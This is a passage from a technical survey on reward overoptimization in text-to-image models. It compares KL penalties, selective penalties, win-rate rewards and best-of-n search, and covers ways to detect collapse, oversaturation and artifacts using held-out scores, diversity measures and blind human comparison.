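Jena and colleagues prove that maximizing expected reward without regularization leads to a single image per prompt. The average reward can't exceed the highest reward of any image, and it equals that reward only if all the probability is on top-scoring images. If only one image has the highest score, the optimal model produces nothing else, and its divergence is infinite.

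The proof also explains why one method tested in the DRaFT experiments failed. The method randomly switched off parts of the reward network, in some runs more than 95% of it, to make the reward harder to exploit. Averaged over the random choices, the result is another fixed reward with its own best image, so the model still collapses.

The lemma assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training reaches the maximum. Neither assumption holds exactly, but SDXL fine-tuned on PickScore with DRaFT still lost nearly all variation in pose and background. If several images tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal. Object detectors, for example, assign the highest score to many different images. A loss of variety under such a reward must come from the training process, because the maximum does not require it.

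Collapse to one image per prompt is a separate problem from overoptimization, although Jena and colleagues call their result the inevitability of reward hacking. Fine-tuning on a perfect measure of quality would also lead to one image per prompt, but that image would be excellent.

### PRDP's sweep of penalty weights

The supplement to *PRDP* contains an early test of KL penalties. The method draws pairs of images for a prompt and trains the model so that the difference in their log-ratios matches the difference in their rewards divided by β. This training objective has the same optimum as the KL-penalized objective. The test compares the method with DDPO, run without a penalty.

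All runs fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 animal names for 250 epochs, with 512 reward queries per epoch. The LAION aesthetic score was the proxy reward, and HPSv2 and PickScore were held out. The scores are averages over 64 images per prompt.

| Model | Penalty weight | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO | None | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
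| PRDP | 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP | 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP | 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

DDPO and the PRDP run with the weakest penalty produced similar images for all the animals, regardless of the prompt. With a penalty weight of 10, PRDP's held-out scores were no worse than the base model's, and its aesthetic score was still almost two points higher. Deng and colleagues conclude that a large penalty weight reduces overoptimization.

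But the runs stopped at very different rewards. The run with the best held-out scores also optimized least, and a DDPO checkpoint saved at an aesthetic score of 7.45 might have looked just as good. Only DDPO and PRDP at 0.1 ended at similar rewards, and both had failed. The sweep therefore shows that a penalty changes where training ends after 250 epochs, but not that it gives better images at the same reward.

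Even the most cautious run diverged far from the base model. In the MIRA experiments, which used similar animal prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, best-of-50 raised the aesthetic score by 0.74. If scores are normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.33 for a single prompt. The run's gain of 1.96 is then about six standard deviations, which requires a divergence of at least 18 nats. Best-of-n would need several hundred million images per prompt for the same gain. The estimate is rough because a heavier upper tail in the scores would lower it.

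### Penalized and unpenalized models at similar rewards

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that a KL penalty mainly changes how long training takes. When the penalized and unpenalized runs reached comparable rewards, both showed qualitatively similar reward hacking. This similarity was judged from how the images look rather than measured, but PRDP's sweep lacks any comparison of runs at similar rewards.

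The one-number example shows why this could be true. A penalty with weight α slows the mean as it approaches 1/α, but the model still passes through the same normal distributions as an unpenalized one, so the two are identical at equal reward. The penalty helps only if training can also change something the reward ignores, such as a second number in the image, which the penalty then pulls back toward its base value. It can therefore remove drift that doesn't affect the reward, but not a fault that raises the reward, because that fault is part of what the model is learning.

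Flow-GRPO (Liu et al.) had concluded the opposite, that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. According to the paper, a run with a suitable penalty weight and longer training can match the reward of an unpenalized run while preserving image quality. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) lists scores with and without the penalty after training on PickScore. PickScore values are multiplied by 100 here.

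| Model | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 22.34 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO without penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| Flow-GRPO with penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

The rewards nearly match, and neither version has a clear advantage on the held-out scores. This supports Liang and colleagues as far as average scores go. However, Liu and colleagues found that the unpenalized model lost its visual diversity on this task even though its quality scores did not fall. Such a loss does not show up in scores computed one image at a time. The penalty may therefore preserve variety at a given reward without preventing the faults that Liang and colleagues describe.

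### Penalizing only suspicious images

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, argue that a penalty is necessary only where the proxy reward is wrong. For each image, they compute the share of the batch that it beats on the proxy reward, then subtract the average of the shares that it beats on ImageReward and on the aesthetic score. A large difference suggests that the model has exploited the proxy reward. They penalize only the images with the largest differences, about 10%. They can also more strongly reinforce the above-average images that differ most from the others in their group.

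The table shows results from training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. Diversity is the average distance between images generated from the same prompt, measured in the feature space of a vision model. Only the run in the second row divided rewards by the group's standard deviation.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
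| No penalty, rewards divided by s | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on all images, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| Penalty on suspicious images, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| The same, with the diversity option | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

The penalty on all images has the same problem as PRDP's sweep, since its good held-out scores come with a much lower reward. The selective penalty is more informative because it reaches the reward of the unpenalized runs with better HPSv3 and diversity. HPSv3 still falls below the base model's value, so the penalty only reduces the damage. Part of its advantage comes from using the scores of two other reward models, which an ordinary KL penalty doesn't have. ImageReward and the aesthetic score are therefore no longer fully held out in this experiment.

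The result for the penalty on all images also suggests that the penalty slows training more than it changes the goal. If the base model satisfies a prompt only 1% of the time, producing only correct images requires a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty for this divergence is only 0.046, while the reward runs from 0 to 1. The ideal solution would therefore satisfy nearly every prompt, and a model that scores 0.81 is far from it. Some of the penalty probably comes from changes in the denoising path that the network cannot avoid.

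A strong penalty can also hold back useful learning. He et al. trained models to draw one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 9% after training with the penalty at β = 0.04, 27% at β = 0.01 and 28% with no penalty. Their full method reached 38%.

That method resets the reference to the current model whenever the divergence passes a threshold. The penalty therefore measures only the distance from a recent version, as in TRI-TSMC, and does not limit the divergence from the base model.

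GRPO-Guard corrects the bias in the probability ratios so that clipping works in both directions. In a comparison on text rendering, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 made Flow-GRPO much slower. GRPO-Guard trained faster and reached a higher combined held-out score, and it also did better when both methods included the penalty.

Liang and colleagues instead train on several rewards at once. Adding HPSv2.1 to GenEval restored backgrounds that training on GenEval alone had removed. With CLIP similarity as a third reward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.924 on GenEval, compared with 0.976 when trained on GenEval alone. They found that extra rewards delay hacking but do not prevent it, and they still recommend early stopping.

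### Why a penalized model can lose variety

The tilted distribution, which maximizes the penalized objective, may itself contain little variety. It multiplies the ratio of two images' probabilities in the base model by exp(Δr/α), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. Suppose that two compositions are equally common in the base model and their rewards differ by 0.05. With α = 0.01, the one with the higher reward becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as common as the other. The other composition almost disappears, even if the difference in reward is an error in the reward model.

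Training may also lose variety that the target contains. Suppose a prompt has ten equally common compositions with the same reward. A model that keeps only one of them has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. With α = 0.01, the penalty is equivalent to 0.023 in reward, so recovering the other nine would barely improve the training objective. This is the mode-seeking tendency that Kim and colleagues attribute to KL-penalized fine-tuning.

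The cause is the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. In the harbor example, a model that generates only daylight scenes and no sunsets has a divergence of just 0.11 nats from the base model. With the order reversed, the divergence is infinite, because the average is then over the base model's images, which include sunsets that the fine-tuned model never generates.

Fan and colleagues use the reversed order in a supervised version of their method, which trains on a fixed set of images from the base model. This order has the opposite weakness, since it can give a small divergence even when the fine-tuned model produces images that the base model never would. If fine-tuning replaced 10% of a model's output with such images and left the rest unchanged, the reversed divergence would be only 0.11 nats, while the divergence in the usual order would be infinite.

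He and colleagues show the problem on a small mixture of normal distributions with several high-reward clusters. DDPO barely raised the reward with a large penalty weight and collapsed onto a few clusters with a small one. Even without a penalty, their diversity option found all the clusters, including one ten times rarer than the others in the base model. The risk is less clear on real images. In the GenEval experiment above, the penalty on all images kept diversity at 21.73, almost the base model's value, but the reward was only 0.81.

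### Setting the strength after training

Choosing a penalty weight by trial takes a lot of compute. Each run in the sweep by Jena and colleagues took 32 hours of H100 GPU time, so testing eight weights took 256 hours for one model and one reward. Several methods instead train once and adjust the strength when generating images.

LoRA scaling multiplies the added matrices by a factor between 0 and 1. Jena and colleagues show that, near the optimum and under a convexity assumption, this is equivalent to training with a quadratic penalty on the change in weights.

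*DeRaDiff*, by Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, combines the predictions of the base and fine-tuned models at each denoising step. It uses a geometric mixture, which multiplies the base model's density raised to the power 1−w by the fine-tuned model's density raised to the power w. If the fine-tuned model matched the tilted distribution with divergence penalty α, mixing the densities of finished images this way would give the tilted distribution with penalty α/w. Mixing at every noisy step only approximates this. The paper reports that the results closely approximate models trained from scratch at other penalty strengths, on several measures of quality and prompt alignment.

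If the base and fine-tuned steps are normal distributions with equal variance, the mixture's mean is a weighted average of theirs. With weight w on the fine-tuned model, the mixed step is w times as far from the base step as the fine-tuned step is, so at a given state it contributes w² times as much to the path divergence. A weight of one half cuts that contribution to a quarter. The total must still be measured, because the mixed sampler visits different states from the fine-tuned one.

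Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), from Jena and colleagues, changes the mixture of the two models during denoising, from the base model alone at the start to the fine-tuned model alone at the end. The reasoning is that early steps determine what kind of picture will emerge, while later steps add detail. The per-step divergence in Flow-GRPO has the opposite emphasis, since it gives the least weight to a change in velocity at the start.

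In tests with two models and two rewards, AIG achieved a better balance of reward and diversity than KL penalties or LoRA scaling. The margin was smaller for models trained on HPSv2 than for those trained on PickScore. The KL penalty may have been at a disadvantage because its gradient passed through only the last denoising step in these runs. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred AIG to unregularized DRaFT for both diversity and quality. The study did not include models trained with a penalty.

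AIG also assumes that every kind of picture the base model produces has a high-reward version nearby. Jena and colleagues note that this usually holds for changes in style but may fail for changes in the number or position of objects, and AIG did not significantly improve how well images matched their prompts.

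## Detecting an exploited reward: collapse, oversaturation and artifacts

Whether a method has exploited the reward depends on what the optimized images look like, so it can't be detected from a divergence estimate. The main checks are a held-out reward, prompt alignment, diversity within a prompt, an artifact check and blind human comparison. Each compares the optimized images with base-model images for the same prompts and misses some failures.

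### Held-out rewards

The easiest check is to track a second, held-out score while the proxy reward rises. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), who introduced DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 and used PickScore as a rough measure of overoptimization. If the held-out score plateaus or falls while the proxy keeps rising, the later gains are suspect.

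Their results also suggest that little of a gain on one reward may carry over to another. Fine-tuning on HPSv2 raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354, while fine-tuning on PickScore raised it only to 0.287, about a fifth of that gain. Most of the gain from direct training therefore seems specific to HPSv2, although some of it may reflect legitimate differences between the two scores.

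A held-out score can rise even when the images are flawed. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on several rewards. The first three scores in the table are held-out preference scores, and the last two measure prompt alignment. PickScore is multiplied by 100.

| Training reward | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | GenEval | UniGenBench |
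|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 | 62.9 | 61.3 |
| HPSv2 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 | 59.3 | 58.8 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP similarity | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| UnifiedReward | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 | 67.3 | 63.6 |

All three fine-tuned models beat the base model on every held-out preference score. Yet training on HPSv2 oversaturated the images, adding CLIP similarity only partly fixed this, and training on UnifiedReward made the images unnaturally dark. If the scored checkpoints were saved before the worst of these artifacts appeared, later ones might not have beaten the base model on every score.

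HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic score probably agree partly because they share CLIP features, but ImageReward, which uses a different network, also rose. A held-out score is most informative when it differs from the proxy in network, training data and the quality it measures.

### Prompt alignment

An alignment check, such as GenEval, tests whether the image contains what the prompt describes. Wang and colleagues' UniGenBench uses 600 prompts, each with one to five specific requirements, and the vision-language model Gemini-2.5-Pro judges whether the image meets each requirement. On a sample of 400 judgments, Gemini agreed with the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at 79%, on logical reasoning and on prompts that combine several concepts.

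This check detected the problem in the HPSv2 run, where GenEval and UniGenBench scores both fell. It would also detect semantic drift in noise optimization, such as DNO's loss of the white cat.

However, alignment checks miss faults in appearance. The model trained on HPSv2 and CLIP similarity passed both checks, as did the one with the dark images. In an example from Hong and colleagues, the detector Grounding DINO gave a clean image and a visibly flawed one the same score, 0.9, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster". A vision-language model fine-tuned to judge prompt alignment scored the flawed image higher, at 1.0 compared with 0.60 for the clean one.

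### Diversity within a prompt

A loss of variety can't be detected by scoring images one at a time, so checking for it requires several independent outputs for each prompt. For best-of-n, this means running the whole search several times and comparing the selected images, because the n candidates within one search come straight from the base model and only show its variety.

LPIPS distance compares two images through the internal features of a pretrained vision network, weighted to match human judgments of similarity. Identical images have a distance of zero. Averaging the distance over all pairs of images generated from the same prompt gives a diversity score for that prompt. LPIPS compares features position by position, so two images of the same dog in different places can have a large distance even though their content barely differs.

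He and colleagues use cosine distance instead. If e_i is the feature vector of image i, the distance between two images is

1 − (e_i · e_j)/(|e_i||e_j|),

and the diversity score is the average over all pairs in the group. This is less sensitive to position, but it depends on what the feature network represents.

An average distance can stay high even when the images collapse into a few clusters. An entropy computed from CLIP vectors detects this better. One way to define it is to scale the CLIP vectors of G images to unit length, fill a matrix with their pairwise inner products divided by G, and compute −Σ λ ln λ from the matrix's eigenvalues λ. The entropy is 0 if all the images have the same vector and ln G if all the vectors are perpendicular. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of distinct images.

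Suppose 24 images fall into two groups of 12 identical images, and the two groups have perpendicular vectors. The average cosine distance is 0.52, and the effective number of images is 2. If every pair were instead 0.52 apart, the average would be the same, but the effective number would be 9.6.

A loss of variety can also worsen demographic bias. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) sorted generated people into four skin-tone categories and measured how far the shares were from equal. The measure is 0 for equal shares and 0.87 if everyone falls into one category. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward raised the ImageReward score from 0.27 to 0.78 and the skin-tone imbalance from 0.57 to 0.66.

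Diversity measures ignore quality, so a varied set of bad images can score well. They also become unreliable once a method optimizes them. Clark and colleagues added LPIPS distance between images in the same training batch to DRaFT's reward. A large weight on this term made the images more varied but overly stylized, and their aesthetic score fell.

### Artifact checks

General image-quality models do not reliably detect structural faults. In Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of clean and flawed images, the quality models MANIQA and DeQA scored the flawed image higher in 122 and 98 pairs, respectively. UnifiedReward did so in only 24 pairs, but it gave both images the same score in 92.

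Hong and colleagues therefore built ArtifactReward from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They started with a simple question about whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure examined the model's mistakes on about 200 labeled images, rewrote the question to address them, and kept the wordings that best predicted the labels. An example of the resulting question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The score is

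p(no)/[p(yes) + p(no)],

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities the model gives to the two answers.

ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, tied in 2 and was wrong in 39. Its 80% accuracy is the best of any score tested, but would be too high if the test pairs overlap with the images used to tune the question. ArtifactReward is useful for finding suspicious images, but it makes too many errors to certify that a single image is sound.

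Oversaturation and darkening are easier to measure. The evaluator can compare the average color saturation and brightness of the optimized images with those of the base model's images. A large shift across unrelated prompts is a warning sign, although some prompts call for vivid colors.

### Blind human comparison

In a blind comparison, people choose between two images for the same prompt, shown in random order, without knowing which method made which. They can notice faults that nobody thought to measure.

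Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward. They generated images for 400 prompts, using the same random seed for both methods in each pair, and asked five people which image was better in quality and prompt alignment. Their own method is a form of RL similar to DDPO. Reward-weighted training gives more weight to the base model's high-scoring images, while RAFT repeatedly trains a model on its own best images. The two automatic scores below come from one of the two prompt sets.

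| Method | ImageReward (proxy) | Aesthetic score (held out) | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest proxy reward, but human raters ranked it fourth. The held-out score was also unreliable, placing RAFT second even though the raters ranked it last and its training had diverged.

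Human comparison also has limits. A model that always produces the same excellent picture could win every comparison between single images. Showing raters a grid of images for each prompt would reveal the repetition. Raters may also overlook small faults or prefer the same vivid colors that the reward model scores highly. With 400 independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so a study of this size cannot separate two methods of nearly equal quality.

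### Reward backpropagation: near-identical images and noise

Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score with 45 animal names as prompts. The images improved at first, but the methods they compared eventually collapsed to very similar high-reward images.

Other rewards caused different problems. Training on HPSv2 made images more colorful and less photorealistic. A larger run combined PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. The resulting model sometimes produced detailed images even when the prompt called for a simple drawing. A prompt-alignment check that only tests for the right objects would miss that error.

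Clark and colleagues' simpler rewards make the mechanism easier to see. When they rewarded images that were hard to compress as JPEGs, strong optimization filled the images with fine texture and gave an octopus more than eight arms. In another experiment, they prompted the model for one animal, such as a mouse, but rewarded images that a classifier labeled as a cat. The model mostly kept the animal's shape and added cat-like texture, which was enough to get the cat label.

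Zhang and colleagues saw a related fault with ImageReward, where models trained with ReFL and DRaFT often generated over-detailed images with high-frequency noise (fine patterns that do not belong to the scene).

The human ranking gives limited support to Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis that gradient-based methods are more prone to reward hacking. ReFL's poor ranking is weak evidence because ReFL had raised the proxy reward much further than the other methods. DRaFT and RL are a fairer comparison because they reached similar rewards (0.818 and 0.845), and people preferred RL. But the RL method continued to train on ordinary captioned images to limit overoptimization, which may explain part of its advantage.

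### Reinforcement learning: oversaturation and structural faults

RL can exploit a reward without using its gradient. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the score rose throughout training, but image quality began to collapse around step 160, with severe oversaturation. Training on UnifiedReward produced a slower drift toward dark images.

They attribute the collapse to an "illusory advantage". When eight images for a prompt have almost identical scores, Flow-GRPO divides by the group's small standard deviation, which turns tiny differences into full-sized training signals, even if those differences are only errors in the reward model. HPSv2 scores vary less within a group than UnifiedReward scores do, which fits HPSv2's earlier collapse.

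Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The resulting model had neither the oversaturation nor the dark style. It also scored higher than the models in the table above on all five measures, including 70.5 on GenEval and 69.5 on UniGenBench.

The illusory advantage can't be the whole explanation, because win rates amplify small differences too. If a judge ranks eight images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, whether the images differ greatly or hardly at all. Win rates do limit the influence of a single image with an extreme score. They may also help because a model that compares two images makes fewer errors than one that scores each image separately.

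A further experiment separates these two possibilities. Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward as the judge but converted its scores into win rates. The dark style largely disappeared, and the average UnifiedReward score was higher than when training on the scores directly (3.20 against 3.14). Changing the objective therefore helped even without a better judge. The evidence for the reduced drift comes from example images rather than a measurement of brightness.

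Hong and colleagues studied Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens instead of by denoising. They trained it for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPSv2, Grounding DINO, the fine-tuned alignment judge, and HPSv2 combined with Grounding DINO. During training, they tracked eight scores covering aesthetics, human preference and prompt alignment.

Each reward mainly improved scores of its own kind. Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for correct objects and prompt alignment. Training on Grounding DINO or the alignment judge had the opposite effect. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (another alignment measure) did not rise consistently under any reward. The combined reward gave smaller, steadier improvements.

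HPSv2 led to images with vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colors, even when combined with Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO and the alignment judge led to simple scenes centered on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. With all four rewards, images often had structural faults such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The ArtifactReward score did not rise meaningfully in any of these runs.

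Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward improved realism. On the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, training on HPSv2 alone lowered the realism rating from GPT-4o from 0.547 to 0.475 while raising the aesthetic rating from 0.553 to 0.653. With ArtifactReward added, realism reached 0.661 and the aesthetic rating was 0.582. On the 1-billion-parameter model, HPSv2 alone raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452, so a reward that reduces realism in a stronger generator can still improve it in a weaker one. Once ArtifactReward is part of the training reward, it is no longer an independent check, so the evaluation needs another judge, which here was GPT-4o.

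### Search: verifier hacking

Ma and colleagues observed verifier hacking in several settings. In their first experiments, the model generated images of ImageNet object classes, and random search kept the ones that a classifier recognized most confidently. This improved a measure of recognizability but reduced variety, and larger searches eventually led to mode collapse. Zero-order search, which makes small changes to the noise, lost less variety.

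In text-to-image generation with FLUX.1-dev, the effects were small. Selecting the best of 96 images by aesthetic score raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38 and lowered CLIP similarity to the prompt from 0.71 to 0.69. Selecting for CLIP similarity instead raised CLIP similarity to 0.82 and lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68. An overall rating by the vision-language model Gemini 1.5 Flash rose in both cases, from 84.3 to about 86.

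Zero-order search was not clearly safer here. With the aesthetic score as the target, it reached 6.33, slightly below random search, and had the same CLIP similarity of 0.69.

Ma and colleagues argue that search avoids the complete collapse seen in fine-tuning because the selected images still come from the base model's distribution. This is true of random search, but best-of-96 could still do serious harm by raising the share of images with a given defect from 1% to as much as 62%.

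*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) shows how much the choice of score matters. The experiments used Infinity-2B, which generates an image's tokens in 13 stages, from coarse to fine. For each prompt, the search kept the best of 195 images according to one score, and a separate benchmark measured whether that image matched the prompt.

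| Score used for selection | Color | Shape | Texture | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Selecting by the aesthetic score made three of the four results worse than no selection. ImageReward did best on color, shape and texture but barely improved spatial relations. Those improved most with LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge prompt alignment.

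In a separate test by Riise and colleagues, most of the drop in CLIP similarity came early in the search. Selecting by aesthetic score lowered CLIP similarity from 0.71 to 0.68 with 54 images and to 0.67 with 390. The aesthetic score rose from 6.06 to 6.92 and then to 7.19.

In Hong and colleagues' artifact test, the aesthetic score rated the flawed image higher in 118 of the 202 pairs, HPSv2 in 94 and ImageReward in 62, with 7 ties. A best-of-2 search choosing between the two images of such a pair would therefore keep the flawed one 58% of the time under the aesthetic score, compared with 50% if it chose at random.

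In practice, the two candidates may both be clean or both be flawed. If a share q of base images is flawed, and the score prefers the flawed image in a share e of mixed pairs, best-of-2 returns a flawed image with probability

q² + 2q(1−q)e.

The table applies this formula to a base model with flaws in 10% of its images, counting ties as half.

| Score used for selection | Flawed image kept in a mixed pair | Flawed images after best-of-2 |
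|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 10.0% |
| Aesthetic score | 58% | 11.5% |
| HPSv2 | 47% | 9.4% |
| ImageReward | 32% | 6.8% |
| ArtifactReward | 20% | 4.6% |

Larger searches strengthen the effect in both directions. If the scores of clean and flawed images are normally distributed with the same spread, these error rates imply that best-of-16 would return a flawed image about 16% of the time with the aesthetic score and 3% with ImageReward. The real figures could differ considerably, because Hong and colleagues chose the pairs for their visible flaws and the images do not represent any one model's output.

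Best-of-n search is affected by the reward's errors even though it uses no gradients and leaves the weights unchanged. It ranks images by the same score that fine-tuning would optimize, so any fault that raises the score becomes more common among the selected images. But best-of-n can only select images with faults the base model already produces, while fine-tuning can also introduce new ones.

### How often rewards are exploited

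None of these studies counts how often an optimized generator produces an exploited image. Clark et al. and Wang et al. show the collapse in example images and report average scores. Ma et al. and Riise et al. measure verifier hacking as a change in average scores. Zhang et al. count human preferences, but not how many of the losing images had high-frequency noise. Hong et al. count the reward models' errors on selected pairs, not the frequency of artifacts in a generator's output.

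Every average score may rise even when optimization introduces a rare but serious fault, for example if 3% of images gain an extra limb and the rest improve slightly. To measure the frequency of such faults directly, people would have to inspect random samples of images from the base and optimized models, without knowing which model made each image, and mark each defect. Detecting an increase from 1% to 4% with 80% probability takes about 420 images from each model.

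## Comparing methods at the same reward gain

Most methods look harmless after a small gain in proxy reward, but many show signs of exploiting it after a large one, so a fair comparison requires every method to reach the same average proxy reward first. Held-out scores, diversity and artifacts can then be compared.

### Fixing the reference

All the methods should start from the same base model and use the same prompts and number of sampling steps. Images from different base models can differ in quality even when their proxy rewards are equal. Kim and colleagues ran DAS, their SMC method, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on the larger SDXL, with PickScore as the proxy. The average PickScore was 0.256 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.255 for SDXL, but ImageReward was 1.06 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1.40 for SDXL.

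The setting for classifier-free guidance must also stay fixed. This kind of guidance makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and extrapolates from the second past the first. A scale of 1 means no extrapolation. Changing the scale changes the distribution of images even though the weights stay the same, so it also changes the reference for the KL divergence. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Anchors Shift the Target*, rewrite a KL-regularized objective from one scale to another. Their identity implies

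KL(p‖p_γ) = KL(p‖p_1) − E_p[ln(p_γ(x)/p_1(x))],

where p_γ is the base model at scale γ and p_1 is the same model without guidance.

In the harbor example, suppose the base model generates sunsets 10% of the time without guidance and 30% of the time with it. A fine-tuned model that generates them 50% of the time is 0.51 nats from the unguided model but only 0.09 nats from the guided one. A paper could report a much smaller divergence by choosing the guided model as the reference.

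The sensible reference for measuring divergence is the base model as people normally run it. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Cao and colleagues use the standard guidance scale of 4.5. Some RL methods train without guidance to save computation, but their divergence should still be measured from the guided base model if that is what users would otherwise run.

### Matching the rewards

The comparison needs results from each method at several strengths. For best-of-n, one pool of images gives the average scores for every n up to the size of the pool. SMC needs runs with different values of α or numbers of particles, and guidance needs runs at different guidance strengths. For fine-tuning, the evaluator saves checkpoints throughout training and repeats training with several penalty weights. All scores should come from newly generated evaluation images, because the images scored in training logs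 may have been generated with fewer denoising steps or different prompts.

The next step is to choose a proxy reward R that every method reaches. If a method has average rewards R₁ and R₂ at two neighboring strengths, with held-out scores h₁ and h₂, linear interpolation gives its held-out score at R:

h = h₁ + (h₂ − h₁)(R − R₁)/(R₂ − R₁).

For scores computed one image at a time, the interpolated value equals the average over a mixture of images from the two settings. The mixture also provides actual images for artifact checks and human comparison. Its KL divergence is at most the interpolated value, because KL divergence is convex. Pairwise diversity should be measured on the mixture itself or at a checkpoint very close to R, because interpolation leaves out pairs with one image from each setting.

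Two methods with the same average reward gain can differ in how evenly that gain is spread across prompts. Suppose one method raises the reward by one standard deviation on each of two prompts, while another raises it by two standard deviations on the first prompt and does not change it on the second. If base scores are normally distributed, the lowest possible divergence averages 0.5 nats per prompt for the first method and 1.0 for the second, because this minimum grows with the square of the gain. The comparison should therefore report the spread of gains across prompts as well as the average.

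Fine-tuning also needs repeated training runs, because a single run could look much better or worse than the method's average. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with three random seeds. Across the seeds, the standard deviation of the average ImageReward was 1.01 for DDPO, 0.64 for DRaFT and 0.03 for DAS.

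### Why final checkpoints mislead

The same experiments include five DDPO checkpoints and a DRaFT model trained with a KL penalty. The prompts were animal names. LPIPS distance here is the average over all pairs of images, including pairs from different prompts.

| Model | Aesthetic score (proxy) | ImageReward | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO, 100 epochs | 6.08 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
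| DDPO, 200 epochs | 6.44 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| DDPO, 300 epochs | 6.70 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| DDPO, 400 epochs | 6.84 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| DDPO, 500 epochs | 6.82 | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| DRaFT with KL penalty, 2,000 epochs | 6.78 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Penalized DRaFT beats DDPO's last checkpoint on both held-out measures at almost the same reward. But DDPO first reaches a reward of 6.78 between epochs 300 and 400, where interpolation gives an ImageReward of 0.45 and an LPIPS distance of about 0.51. At that point, DDPO has the higher ImageReward, and DRaFT is ahead only on diversity. Changing the checkpoint alone reverses the ImageReward ranking, though the difference may not be real given the variation between seeds.

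Interpolation should stop at the first peak in reward, because a run can reach the same reward twice with very different images, and the earlier point is the fair one to compare. Over the last 100 epochs, from 400 to 500, the aesthetic score barely changed while ImageReward fell by 0.72.

### Which gains are within reach

A calculation before the experiment can show whether two methods could reach the same reward at all. The ceiling on the reward gain, σ√(2·KL), can be turned around to give the lowest divergence for a given gain:

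KL ≥ gain²/(2σ²).

σ is the standard deviation of scores among base images for one prompt. The table assumes a base model average of 5.5 on the aesthetic score and a σ of 0.5. The last column instead uses a σ of 0.33, which is roughly the value implied by the best-of-50 result in the MIRA experiments.

| Target aesthetic score | Lowest KL, σ = 0.5 (nats) | Best-of-n needed, σ = 0.5 | Lowest KL, σ = 0.33 (nats) |
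|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.1 |
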